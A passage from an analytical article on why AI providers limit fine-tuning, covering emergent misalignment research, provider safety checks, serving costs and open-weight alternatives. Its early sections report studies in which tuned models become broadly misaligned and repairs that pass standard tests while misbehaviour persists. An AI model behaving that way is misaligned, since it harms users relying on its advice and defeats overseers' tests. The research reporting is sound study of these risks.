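where both terms are lists of the model's internal values and the cosine is 1 when the two point the same way. They then tuned the model and scored its answers for harmfulness. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the prompts closest to the training data drew the worst answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Rewriting the same training content in another format, such as medical advice as code, cut the effect by about half. A model that simply has an instruction to play an evil character shows no such pattern with distance.

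A language model assigned the scores, and its agreement with human raters was only moderate (a correlation of 0.60). Still, the pattern is consistent enough to matter for testing. If Li and colleagues are right, a tuned support model is at its worst on support questions. A provider's general safety test contains few of these, but the customer's own tests cover them.

### Size

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open-weight models. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Two of the open models became misaligned in both training runs, and three others in one of the two runs. The two that became misaligned both times were the only instruction-trained models of the 12 with more than 200 billion weights.

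*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment also fell in GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models, with 235 and 397 billion weights. If the effect does grow with model size, a provider has a reason to let customers fine-tune its small models but not its large ones, which is roughly what Google does.

I would not rely too heavily on the correlation with size, because it is moderate (0.67) and based on only 13 models. Li and colleagues also produced the effect in small models, with 14 to 32 billion weights, using training data that included bad medical and financial advice as well as code.

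### Repairs that may not hold

Several groups have found ways to undo or avoid the damage. In OpenAI's experiments, 200 harmless examples were enough to restore a model tuned on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learn the task first and become misaligned later, so stopping early helps. In five of the seven cases where an open model became misaligned, an earlier saved copy had at least 90 percent of the task skill and no measurable misalignment. They couldn't inspect copies of GPT-4o partway through training, but a much lower learning rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the skill.

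*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) combines two defences during training. One mixes in examples of the model reporting on itself, and the other changes how the training prompts present the bad behaviour. Together they worked better than either did alone.

Other results are less encouraging. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that models recovered after a handful of good examples, but most of the recovery came from a difference in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could push the models back and forth between good and bad behavior repeatedly. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three common repairs and found that each can leave a model that passes the standard tests but still misbehaves on requests resembling its training data.

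Misalignment is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that the reported rate depends on the judge and the scoring threshold, and that a model that has only lost ability can look misaligned. Two models with the same rate may fail in different ways.

This uncertainty is probably worse for a provider than the effect itself. Most customers' tuned models are likely to be fine, but a provider with thousands of them has no cheap and reliable way to find the ones that aren't.

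### What providers check

Microsoft screens the training file before training. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories it found and doesn't charge for the job. After training, Microsoft tests the model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including violence, hate, self-harm, illegal acts and sensitive data. Each category has a pass mark, and OpenAI blocks any model that misses one. It also tells customers to run their own tests.

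These checks catch only some of the problem. One GPT-4.1 experiment in *Self-Modeling Interventions* set off OpenAI's safeguards, but researchers continued to produce emergent misalignment in GPT models they had tuned through OpenAI's API. The checks' categories mostly describe kinds of content, so a model that has become subtly deceptive or careless with its advice may pass every check.

Safety tests also block harmless models. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer had trained GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into analysis plans. The model failed the tests, and so did a new one trained on an older file, even though that file had passed before with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out a fix and suggested waiting a day or two. Every false alarm like this creates some support work for the provider, and the customer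 can't do much about it.

### The Future of Life Institute's indicator

The institute's index has an indicator called "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning". It separates tuning on the company's own platform, where the filters stay on, from releasing the weights, which anyone can then tune without the filters. The table gives the entries in the summer 2026 edition, with evidence up to June 3.

| Company | Strongest model | Its weights | Tunable on a hosted service | Other models with released weights |
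|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Protected | Claude 3 Haiku | None listed |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Protected | Three GPT-4.1 models and o4-mini, closing | gpt-oss |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Protected | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite | Gemma |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Protected | None listed | Llama |
| xAI | Grok 4.2 | Protected | None listed | Grok 1 |
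| DeepSeek | V4 | Released | None listed | None listed |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | Released | None listed | None listed |
| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | Protected | None listed | Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 |
| Mistral | Large 3 | Released | None listed | None listed |

The Anthropic entry was already out of date because AWS had stopped accepting new tuning jobs for Claude 3 Haiku in March. The OpenAI entry leaves out GPT-5, which Microsoft was offering to invited customers for fine-tuning by then.

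The institute considers hosted tuning the responsible option, one that "preserves core safety guardrails while enabling responsible customization". By that standard, closing its service doesn't make OpenAI safer. Research on emergent misalignment suggests the standard is a little generous, because a model can behave badly even while its filter stays on. The reviewers gave each company one grade covering nine indicators, so there is no separate grade for fine-tuning.

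In the winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute named Gemini 2.5 Pro as Google's strongest model and listed it as tunable. Meta's strongest model at that time, Llama 4 Maverick, had open weights. By summer 2026, Google no longer offered tuning for its strongest model, and Meta no longer released the weights of its own.

### Running a thousand customers' models

A provider keeps its prices low by handling many requests at once. In each step the processors have to read the model's weights from memory, and that takes about as long for one request as for sixty. Suppose a step takes 20 milliseconds plus half a millisecond for each request in the batch. The machine time per token is then

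time = (20 + 0.5 × n) / n milliseconds

where n is the number of requests in the batch. With 64 requests a token takes 0.8 milliseconds, and with two it takes 10.5, or 13 times as long. Private copies, like the tuned versions of Claude 3 Haiku that AWS rented out by the hour, would mostly run in very small batches or sit idle.

Adapters avoid most of that. The machine computes the base model's part for all 64 requests together, then adds each customer's correction. If the correction raises the time each request adds from 0.5 to 0.7 milliseconds, the time per token goes up by about 25 percent.

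Adapters can also slow a model's responses. For a model with a trillion weights, an adapter of half a percent is five billion numbers, or about 10 gigabytes, so a thousand customers would need 10 terabytes. The provider can't keep all of that on its processors, so a customer who hasn't used the model for a while has to wait for the adapter to load. Providers also speed up large models by using a small model to predict the next few words, which the large model then checks. Those predictions are wrong more often when tuning has changed how the large model writes.

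None of this looks prohibitive. Google charges at most one and a half times the base price for a tuned model. In 2025 Microsoft offered developers a tier for testing tuned GPT-4.1 models with 24 hours of free hosting and payment by the token, which would make little sense if each model needed its own machine. (*Persona-Model Collapse* describes tuning through OpenAI's API as changing all the weights. If that is right, OpenAI's costs may have been considerably higher than Google's.)

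### Old models and new ones

An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so the provider has to keep the old model running for as long as customers depend on their adapters, even after everyone else has switched to a newer model. By the formula above, the old model costs nearly seven times as much per token when its batches shrink from 64 requests to four.

The largest models use the most processors per copy, so they are the most expensive to keep running for a few customers. This seems to me the best cost-based reason for offering fine-tuning only on small models, and it fits how quickly OpenAI is shutting down the base models its customers tuned.

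Each new base model also needs its own tuning support. Engineers have to adapt the training software, find settings that work and repeat the safety tests. Google made supervised tuning generally available for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite more than five months after releasing the model, and had released several newer models by then. When a flagship model is replaced after only a few months, tuning for it may arrive just as customers are ready to switch.

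Processors can't do other work while they train customers' adapters or hold a half-idle old model. This matters little if the provider has spare capacity. If it is short, it gives up what the same machines could have earned from ordinary requests or contributed to the next model. The provider could charge more to make up for this, as AWS did with its hourly rates, but it would lose small customers such as the pump maker. OpenAI's steep price cut on GPT-5.6 Luna suggests that it wasn't short of processors for small models at least, though the cut is weak evidence about large ones.

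### How much demand there was

OpenAI's claim that demand fell is hard to check because the company published no figures to support it. The closest public figure comes from Microsoft's cloud. In February, davevoutila wrote that "hundreds of customers" had run trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

At the 2024 launch price of tuned GPT-4o, a trillion tokens would bring in between $3.75 million and $15 million, depending on the mix of input and output, and GPT-4o mini costs far less. That is little revenue for a company of Microsoft's size. The customers were large users, since a trillion tokens across 500 of them averages two billion each. The pump maker, at 100 questions a day and 2,500 tokens per question, would use about 91 million a year.

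This partly supports OpenAI's account. Tuning may never have been worthwhile for many companies, though those that did benefit used it heavily. But that doesn't explain why other providers kept investing in tuning. Microsoft was adding open-weight models to its tuning service in late 2025, and Google added its latest Flash model in November 2026.

### Lock-in and control

Tuning ties customers to a provider because they can't take a tuned model elsewhere, whereas they can move a prompt and a folder of documents in a day or so. A company that mainly wanted to lock customers in would therefore offer more tuning, on its best models, and keep those models running. Withholding tuning is evidence against the common suspicion that lock-in is the providers' main aim.

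Providers sell cached tokens at steep discounts, which is evidence against a second commercial theory, that they withhold fine-tuning because long prompts sell more tokens. The discounts would be odd if the aim were to earn money from long prompts.

Control over who may specialise a model is a more convincing motive. With gated access, a provider can choose its partners, negotiate the price and refuse a competitor. Microsoft's invitation-only tuning of GPT-5 would allow all three. A general tuning service for the best Claude model would compete to some extent with Anthropic's own joint venture for building custom systems.

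Restricting access doesn't reveal a provider's motive. A provider worried about misuse would want to know its customers, and one worried about support costs would limit their number. Reinforcement fine-tuning in particular requires support, because it needs a good grader and most newcomers will need help writing one.

### Where safety fails to explain the record

Safety alone does not determine whether a provider offers fine-tuning, since companies with the same model can have different policies. OpenAI never put GPT-5 on its public list of models for fine-tuning, while Microsoft tunes the same model for customers it approves.

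Google's choices don't follow a simple safety rule either. Anyone can tune Gemini 3.8 Flash. It is smaller than GPT-5, but it came out a year later and may well be more capable. If the danger depended on ability alone, it would be strange to restrict tuning of GPT-5 and leave Gemini 3.8 Flash open.

A better version of the safety argument is based on how much risk tuning adds to what already exists. Somebody who wants a model without safeguards can download DeepSeek V4 or GLM-5 without any provider's consent. Allowing tuning of a hosted model therefore adds little risk if the model is no stronger than those, and more if it is far ahead of them. On this view, Google is right to allow tuning of Flash models and hold back its strongest ones. But the argument doesn't explain why OpenAI is also ending tuning of GPT-4.1 nano, which is weaker than many models anyone can download.

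Cost and low demand explain that closure better. They also explain why providers prefer to offer fine-tuning on small models. Safety adds to the cost because each new base model needs its own tests. Cost and safety are both reasons to withhold fine-tuning of the strongest models, so a company doesn't have to decide which one it is acting on. There is less evidence that providers deliberately plan to control specialised products, although withholding fine-tuning gives them that control anyway.

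### Prudence and concentration

Those who think withholding is prudent can argue that little is known about how to certify a tuned model as safe. Fixes for emergent misalignment are recent, some only hide it from the usual tests, and the effect appears to be stronger in large models. Customers who can't tune a frontier model lose some consistency of style and perhaps some judgement in its answers, but a provider that approves an unsafe tuned model could face much greater harm and would find out only after the model was in use.

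The argument against withholding fine-tuning is that it limits who can build specialised products. If only the provider and its invited partners can fine-tune the best models, a small company limited to prompting has to compete with rivals that can do both. The pump maker might have better fault records and still lose to a larger manufacturer with a Microsoft account team. Providers also sell their own products, so they decide who may specialise a model in markets they may want to enter.

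How serious this is depends on how much better a fine-tuned frontier model is than one given a good prompt. Fine-tuning adds very little for facts, as the experiments on new knowledge showed. It could add a good deal for judgement that people can grade but can't write down, and the worry about concentration has some merit there.

A provider could address much of that worry without opening fine-tuning to everyone. It could publish conditions for access, such as a verified identity, a minimum set of tests and a named person responsible for the model, and accept any customer who meets them. OpenAI's identity check for reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini was a step in that direction.

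## Building on open-weight models instead

A company that no provider will approve for fine-tuning can still download an open-weight model and train it. The company can choose the training method and when to retire the model, but it also has to do the training and keep the model running. Four companies have published enough about doing this to compare.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, describes its models in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) and on its *Composer* product page. Intercom, which sells a customer service agent called Fin, introduced its model in *Announcing Fin Apex*, and Open Source For You's *Intercom Beats Frontier AI With Open-Weights Post-Training* lists the scores. Staff at the hedge fund Bridgewater wrote Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*. Chen, Parker and colleagues explain in *Thomson* (2026) how Thomson Reuters trained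 a model for legal, tax and news work.

| | Cursor, Composer 2.5 | Intercom, Apex 1.0 | Bridgewater | Thomson Reuters, Thomson-1.0-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight, not named | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.5-397B |
| What the score measures | Coding tasks from Cursor's engineers | Support questions resolved | Financial documents sorted correctly | Average over legal, tax, news and general tests |
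| Tuned model | 63.2% | 73.1% | 84.7% | 78.5% |
| Best closed model in the comparison | 64.8% | 71.1% | 78.2% | 79.5% |

Each company measured its own scores, and the closed models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier.

### Cursor: code and simulated sessions

Kimi K2.5 comes from the Chinese lab Moonshot and has about a trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Cursor trained it in two stages:

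1. **Continued pretraining** on a large mix of text, mostly code.
2. **Reinforcement learning** in simulated Cursor sessions, with the same tools as the real product. The score depends mainly on whether the code works, with smaller rewards for style and communication.

Cursor tested the value of the first stage by giving copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, three different amounts of continued pretraining, followed by identical reinforcement learning. Copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards at the end. Training on raw documents worked much less well in the experiments on facts, but Cursor had far more text, and its second stage taught the model to use what it had learned.

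The score also includes a penalty for effort:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

where x is a weighted count of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 2, for example, the penalty is x / (1 + x). The first unit of effort then costs 0.5 and the tenth only 0.009. A model trained this way hurries on easy tasks but loses little by working longer on a hard one.

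Cursor's training helped most with the kind of work Cursor does. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2 scored 61.3 and the untuned Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 there when Cursor ran it and 73.0 when Moonshot did, so the gain was between 0.7 and 8.6 points.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on the coding index of Artificial Analysis, an outside firm. It scored 63 points, behind Claude Opus 4.7 with 67 and GPT-5.5 with 65, both at high reasoning settings. Composer 2.5 averaged 6.7 minutes and $0.44 per task, while Opus 4.7 at its highest setting cost $4.14. The evidence is therefore stronger for Composer 2.5's lower cost than for better quality.

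Cursor sells Composer only inside its own product. It is moving away from open-weight models and is training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. In June, 机器之心 (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, reported that SpaceX was buying Cursor for $60 billion and that the new model has more than 1.5 trillion weights.

### Intercom: support conversations and their outcomes

Apex replaced Claude Sonnet 4.0 as the model that writes Fin's answers. Intercom trained it by reinforcement learning on whether real customers' problems got solved, according to VentureBeat. One large gaming customer's resolution rate rose from 68 to 75 percent overnight. But Sonnet 4.0 was an old model by then, and Apex led the best newer models by two points.

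A two-point gain is still worth having at Intercom's size. Fin resolves about two million issues a week, so if the 73.1 percent rate applies to all its conversations, two points are about 55,000 more resolved issues a week. For the pump maker, with 100 questions a day, the same gain would be two more resolved questions a day. Intercom also reports that Fin answers in 3.7 seconds, 0.6 seconds faster than the next-fastest model, at about a fifth of the cost of using a frontier model directly. Intercom's figures are all self-reported.

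Apex doesn't contain the private knowledge of Intercom's customers. Intercom, now called Fin, uses separate models to search each customer's help pages and rank the passages, and Apex writes its answer from those. Apex's training data consists of past conversations with identifying details removed. So training teaches the model how to answer, ask for clarification and hand over to a person, while the prompt supplies the facts. The same combination suited the pump maker's tickets and manual.

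### Bridgewater: judgement that experts can't write down

Bridgewater wanted a model to pick out the documents its investors would find worth reading. Frontier models averaged about 50 percent on six such tasks with a simple prompt. Instructions written by the investors raised that to the mid-70s, and automatic prompt improvement didn't raise it further. The investors could label a document in seconds but couldn't fully explain how they did it.

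Bridgewater first bought labels from people who weren't experts, and many were wrong. It trained a model on those labels, ran the model on the same documents, and sent its investors only the documents where the model's answer differed from the label. The pump maker could shorten its 100 hours of checking tickets in the same way. If the model's diagnosis differed from the technician's on 450 of the 3,000 tickets, checking those would take 15 hours. This method misses any mistake that the technicians make consistently, because the model learns it too.

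The training ran on Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines, and the standard recipe wasn't enough. Ordinary reinforcement learning took Qwen3-235B from 44.8 to 73.5 percent, still below the best prompted frontier model. One of the changes that took it to 84.7 was a different score for each answer:

score = reward − β × average(log p_student − log p_teacher)

The student is the model in training, the teacher is an earlier copy of it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The student is penalized when its answers become much less probable under the teacher. Every 20 steps, Bridgewater replaced the teacher with the current student if the student had its best score so far on the validation questions.

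A company that trains an open-weight model can write a penalty like this itself and use self-distillation or the strict version of context distillation.

Bridgewater puts the cost per task at one fourteenth of the frontier model's. The post appeared on the website of the company that sells Tinker, and Bridgewater ran the tests on data that outsiders can't see.

### Thomson Reuters: the bill

Thomson Reuters reported that the final training run for its large model used 87,842 hours on Nvidia B200 processors and cost less than $450,000. The whole programme, including staff, experts, experiments and reusable software, cost about $40 million. Up to three dozen engineers and scientists worked on it.

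Training raised the average score from 73.0 to 78.5, and the score on a benchmark of long legal tasks from 70.6 to 85.7, just behind Claude Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues name coding, which fell from 43.9 to 39.9, as the only domain with mild forgetting. But in their results, factuality also fell from 76.2 to 73.7, and a measure of robustness fell from 66.7 to 60.3.

In a blind test, legal experts preferred Thomson's answers to those of five OpenAI and Anthropic models. But Thomson's model had access to licensed legal databases while the others had only the web, so some of that preference is due to the documents rather than the training.

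The base model also reflected its maker's political slant. Qwen3.5-397B scored 51.5 on a test of political neutrality. Thomson Reuters raised the score to 85.3 by retraining the model with about 210 processor hours, or roughly $1,000 of computing. The retraining also cut the model's resistance to adversarial prompts from 95.9 to 78.8, but later training recovered most of that loss.

### How far behind open-weight models are

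Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index. The gap on that index is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Public benchmarks may overstate how well open models perform, because developers can train for the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. A company's own task is a private test, so the longer figure may be a better estimate of the lag it will see.

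### When the weaker model wins

A model can fail at a company's task because it isn't capable enough or because it lacks information about what the company counts as a good answer. A few months of progress in AI models mostly helps with the first problem. Examples help with the second, and no frontier model has been trained on Bridgewater's labels. On Bridgewater's tasks, training added 40 points to the score of a base model that started well below the prompted frontier models.

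A model's size matters little when the task is narrow enough. Snorkel AI trained a model with 4 billion weights to answer financial questions by querying a database, and it beat the untuned 235-billion-weight model from the same family. Mercor (2026) used fewer than 1,000 expert-labelled tasks to nearly double an open model's score on a test of office work. Snorkel sells training data and Mercor sells experts' work, so both gain from such results, but Mercor has released its training script and the resulting weights for others to check.

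Tuned models do worse than frontier models when the task needs broad ability. Composer 2.5 scored 69.3 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, while GPT-5.5 scored 82.7. Thomson scored 39.9 on coding, compared with 57.4 for Claude Opus 4.8.

A fine-tuned open-weight model can also lose its lead when the closed models improve. On Cursor's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost ten points higher than Opus 4.5, which is more than Bridgewater's entire lead. But Bridgewater found GPT-5.4 only marginally better than GPT-5.2 on its own tasks, which suggests that a lead lasts longer in tasks that depend on unwritten judgement than in coding.

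Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open models to spread in repetitive automation, and closed labs to dominate in at least one other area, possibly by training directly on user feedback. Cursor already does this, turning users' reactions into rewards and releasing an improved version of its Composer model several times a day. This kind of training requires a product with a great many users, which most companies don't have.

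### Services that do the training

A company can tune an open-weight model without buying processors, because cloud providers and specialist firms will run the training. Only some of them let the customer take the tuned model elsewhere.

| Service | What it tunes | Can the customer take the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon's Nova models and a few open-weight ones | No |
| Amazon SageMaker | Most open-weight models, and Nova | Yes for open-weight models, no for Nova |
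| Amazon Nova Forge | Partly trained versions of Nova | No |
| Microsoft Foundry | OpenAI models and some open-weight ones | No for OpenAI models; for open ones, the safe route is to train on rented Azure machines |
| Google's open-model tuning | Gemma, Llama and Qwen models | Yes, Google writes them to the customer's storage |
| Tinker | Open-weight models, including very large ones | Yes |

Bedrock requires the least work from the customer. In February, Amazon extended its reinforcement fine-tuning to two mid-sized open models, GPT OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B, and it runs the tuned model for the customer. With SageMaker, the customer rents machines and training software and has more choices to make. Nova Forge lets a customer mix its own data with Amazon's at an early stage of a Nova model's training. Cursor did something similar with Kimi, but the customized Nova model can run only at Amazon.

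Tinker gives the customer more control than the others. The customer's program requests each training step, and Thinking Machines runs it on its own processors. According to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*, the supported models include Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2, prices are set per million tokens, and customers can download saved copies of their models.

In July, Thinking Machines added its own model, Inkling, which anyone can download. The developer Simon Willison quotes the company as acknowledging that Inkling "is not the strongest overall model available today" and saying that it built the model as a good base for customisation.

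The right to download an adapter matters most with open-weight models, because anyone can get the base model too. A company with a Qwen adapter therefore has the files it needs to move to another host. An adapter for GPT-4.1 would be unusable outside OpenAI and Microsoft, even if the company had the file.

### What it costs to run

A processor costs money even when no questions arrive. Thomson Reuters' figures work out to at most $5.12 per processor hour, so $5 is a fair rough estimate. A B200 has 192 GB of memory. At one byte per weight, a model needs about one gigabyte for every billion weights, plus memory for the requests in progress.

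| Model | Memory for the weights | B200s needed | Cost for 30 days | Cost per question at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 35 GB | 1 | $3,600 | $1.20 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 GB | 4 | $14,400 | $4.80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,040 GB | 8 | $28,800 | $9.60 |

These costs are for a single machine with no backup and exclude the staff who look after it. Running the smallest model only in office hours, about 220 hours a month, would cost $1,100, or 37 cents a question. Gemini 3.5 Flash with the whole manual cached costs about 2.5 cents a question.

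By the break-even reasoning used for tuning, running the smallest open-weight model around the clock costs less than using Gemini 3.5 Flash above about 4,800 questions a day. It costs less than GPT-6 Luna above about 83,000 a day, or nearly one a second.

Small companies can avoid most of this cost by using a host that runs one open base model for many customers, loads each customer's adapter when a request arrives, and charges by the token. They then depend again on another company's list of supported models, but they can take the adapter to another host if theirs drops the base model.

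The company also takes over work that hosted providers do for their customers. It has to filter harmful requests and answers, watch for the side effects of tuning that made providers cautious, and install security updates. It also has to decide when a newer open model is good enough to justify repeating the tuning.

### Licences and other models' outputs

Open-weight models still come with licence conditions. Inkling and many Qwen models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification and mainly requires users to keep the copyright and licence notices. Moonshot's licence for its Kimi models requires very large commercial products to display the model's name. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission.

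When reports identified Kimi K2.5 as the base of Composer 2, Moonshot confirmed that Cursor was using the Kimi model through an "authorized commercial partnership" with the hosting company Fireworks (Willison, 2026).

The more common problem is training data written by another model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models. A model that sorts pump faults hardly competes with ChatGPT or Claude, but a lawyer should read the terms before the company has Claude write 3,000 training answers for Qwen.

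Old records can raise the same question. GPT and Claude models wrote Fin's answers before Apex, so a company with similar logs needs to know which parts it may train on. If the pump maker's technicians now edit drafts from a hosted model, their approved replies also contain that model's text. The 3,000 older tickets don't have this problem because people wrote them.

Using an open-weight model as the teacher is simpler if its licence allows it. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), Thinking Machines did this for Inkling, using data from Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the final training phase. Thomson Reuters accepted only permissively licensed training data and used open-weight models as judges.

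### The European one-third test

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to, among other things, document the model and publish a summary of its training data. It doesn't say when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this question. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original.

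A company that can't know or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model counts as a systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't.

- **The pump maker** would be far below either threshold. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × weights × tokens. Tuning a 30-billion-weight model on the tickets for four epochs takes 6 × 30 billion × 4.8 million, or about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations. The lower threshold is almost 40,000 times that.
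- **Thomson Reuters** used 4.6 × 10²³ operations. If it had to use a fixed threshold, that is about 14 times the lower one and a seventh of the higher one, so the answer would depend on the legal status of Qwen3.5-397B.
- **Cursor** says that its own training accounts for 85 percent of the computing behind Composer 2.5. That is almost six times what went into the base model, so Composer passes the one-third mark easily.

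A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes. The European Commission began enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The test concerns only the duties of model providers. A company that uses even a lightly tuned model for a high-risk purpose, such as choosing job applicants, will have other duties from December 2027.

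### What a small firm can build

Open weights allow some products that no closed API does. The pump maker could put a small tuned model on a laptop for technicians who work offline in ships' engine rooms. It could keep one version unchanged for ten years if a customer's safety rules require it. It could also sort very large numbers of recordings or tickets, a volume at which even a cheap API becomes expensive.

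A firm without a training team can do simpler tuning, such as training a mid-sized model on labels, format or tone. It can upload a few thousand good examples to a managed service and pay a host by the token. Bridgewater's result is harder to copy because the standard recipe fell short and somebody had to know what to try next. Such a firm could not reproduce Composer, Apex or Thomson, which took large teams. Intercom and Cursor also learn from a stream of user outcomes that a company with 100 questions a day will never have.

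Such a firm can instead pay for access to a specialised model that another company has trained. *Never stop disrupting yourself; introducing the Fin API platform* announces that outside developers can use Intercom's customer service models through an API. The pump maker could connect its manual to Apex, which has already learned from millions of support conversations. The firm would again depend on a provider that can change the price or withdraw the model, and it couldn't teach the model how its own technicians judge a rattle.
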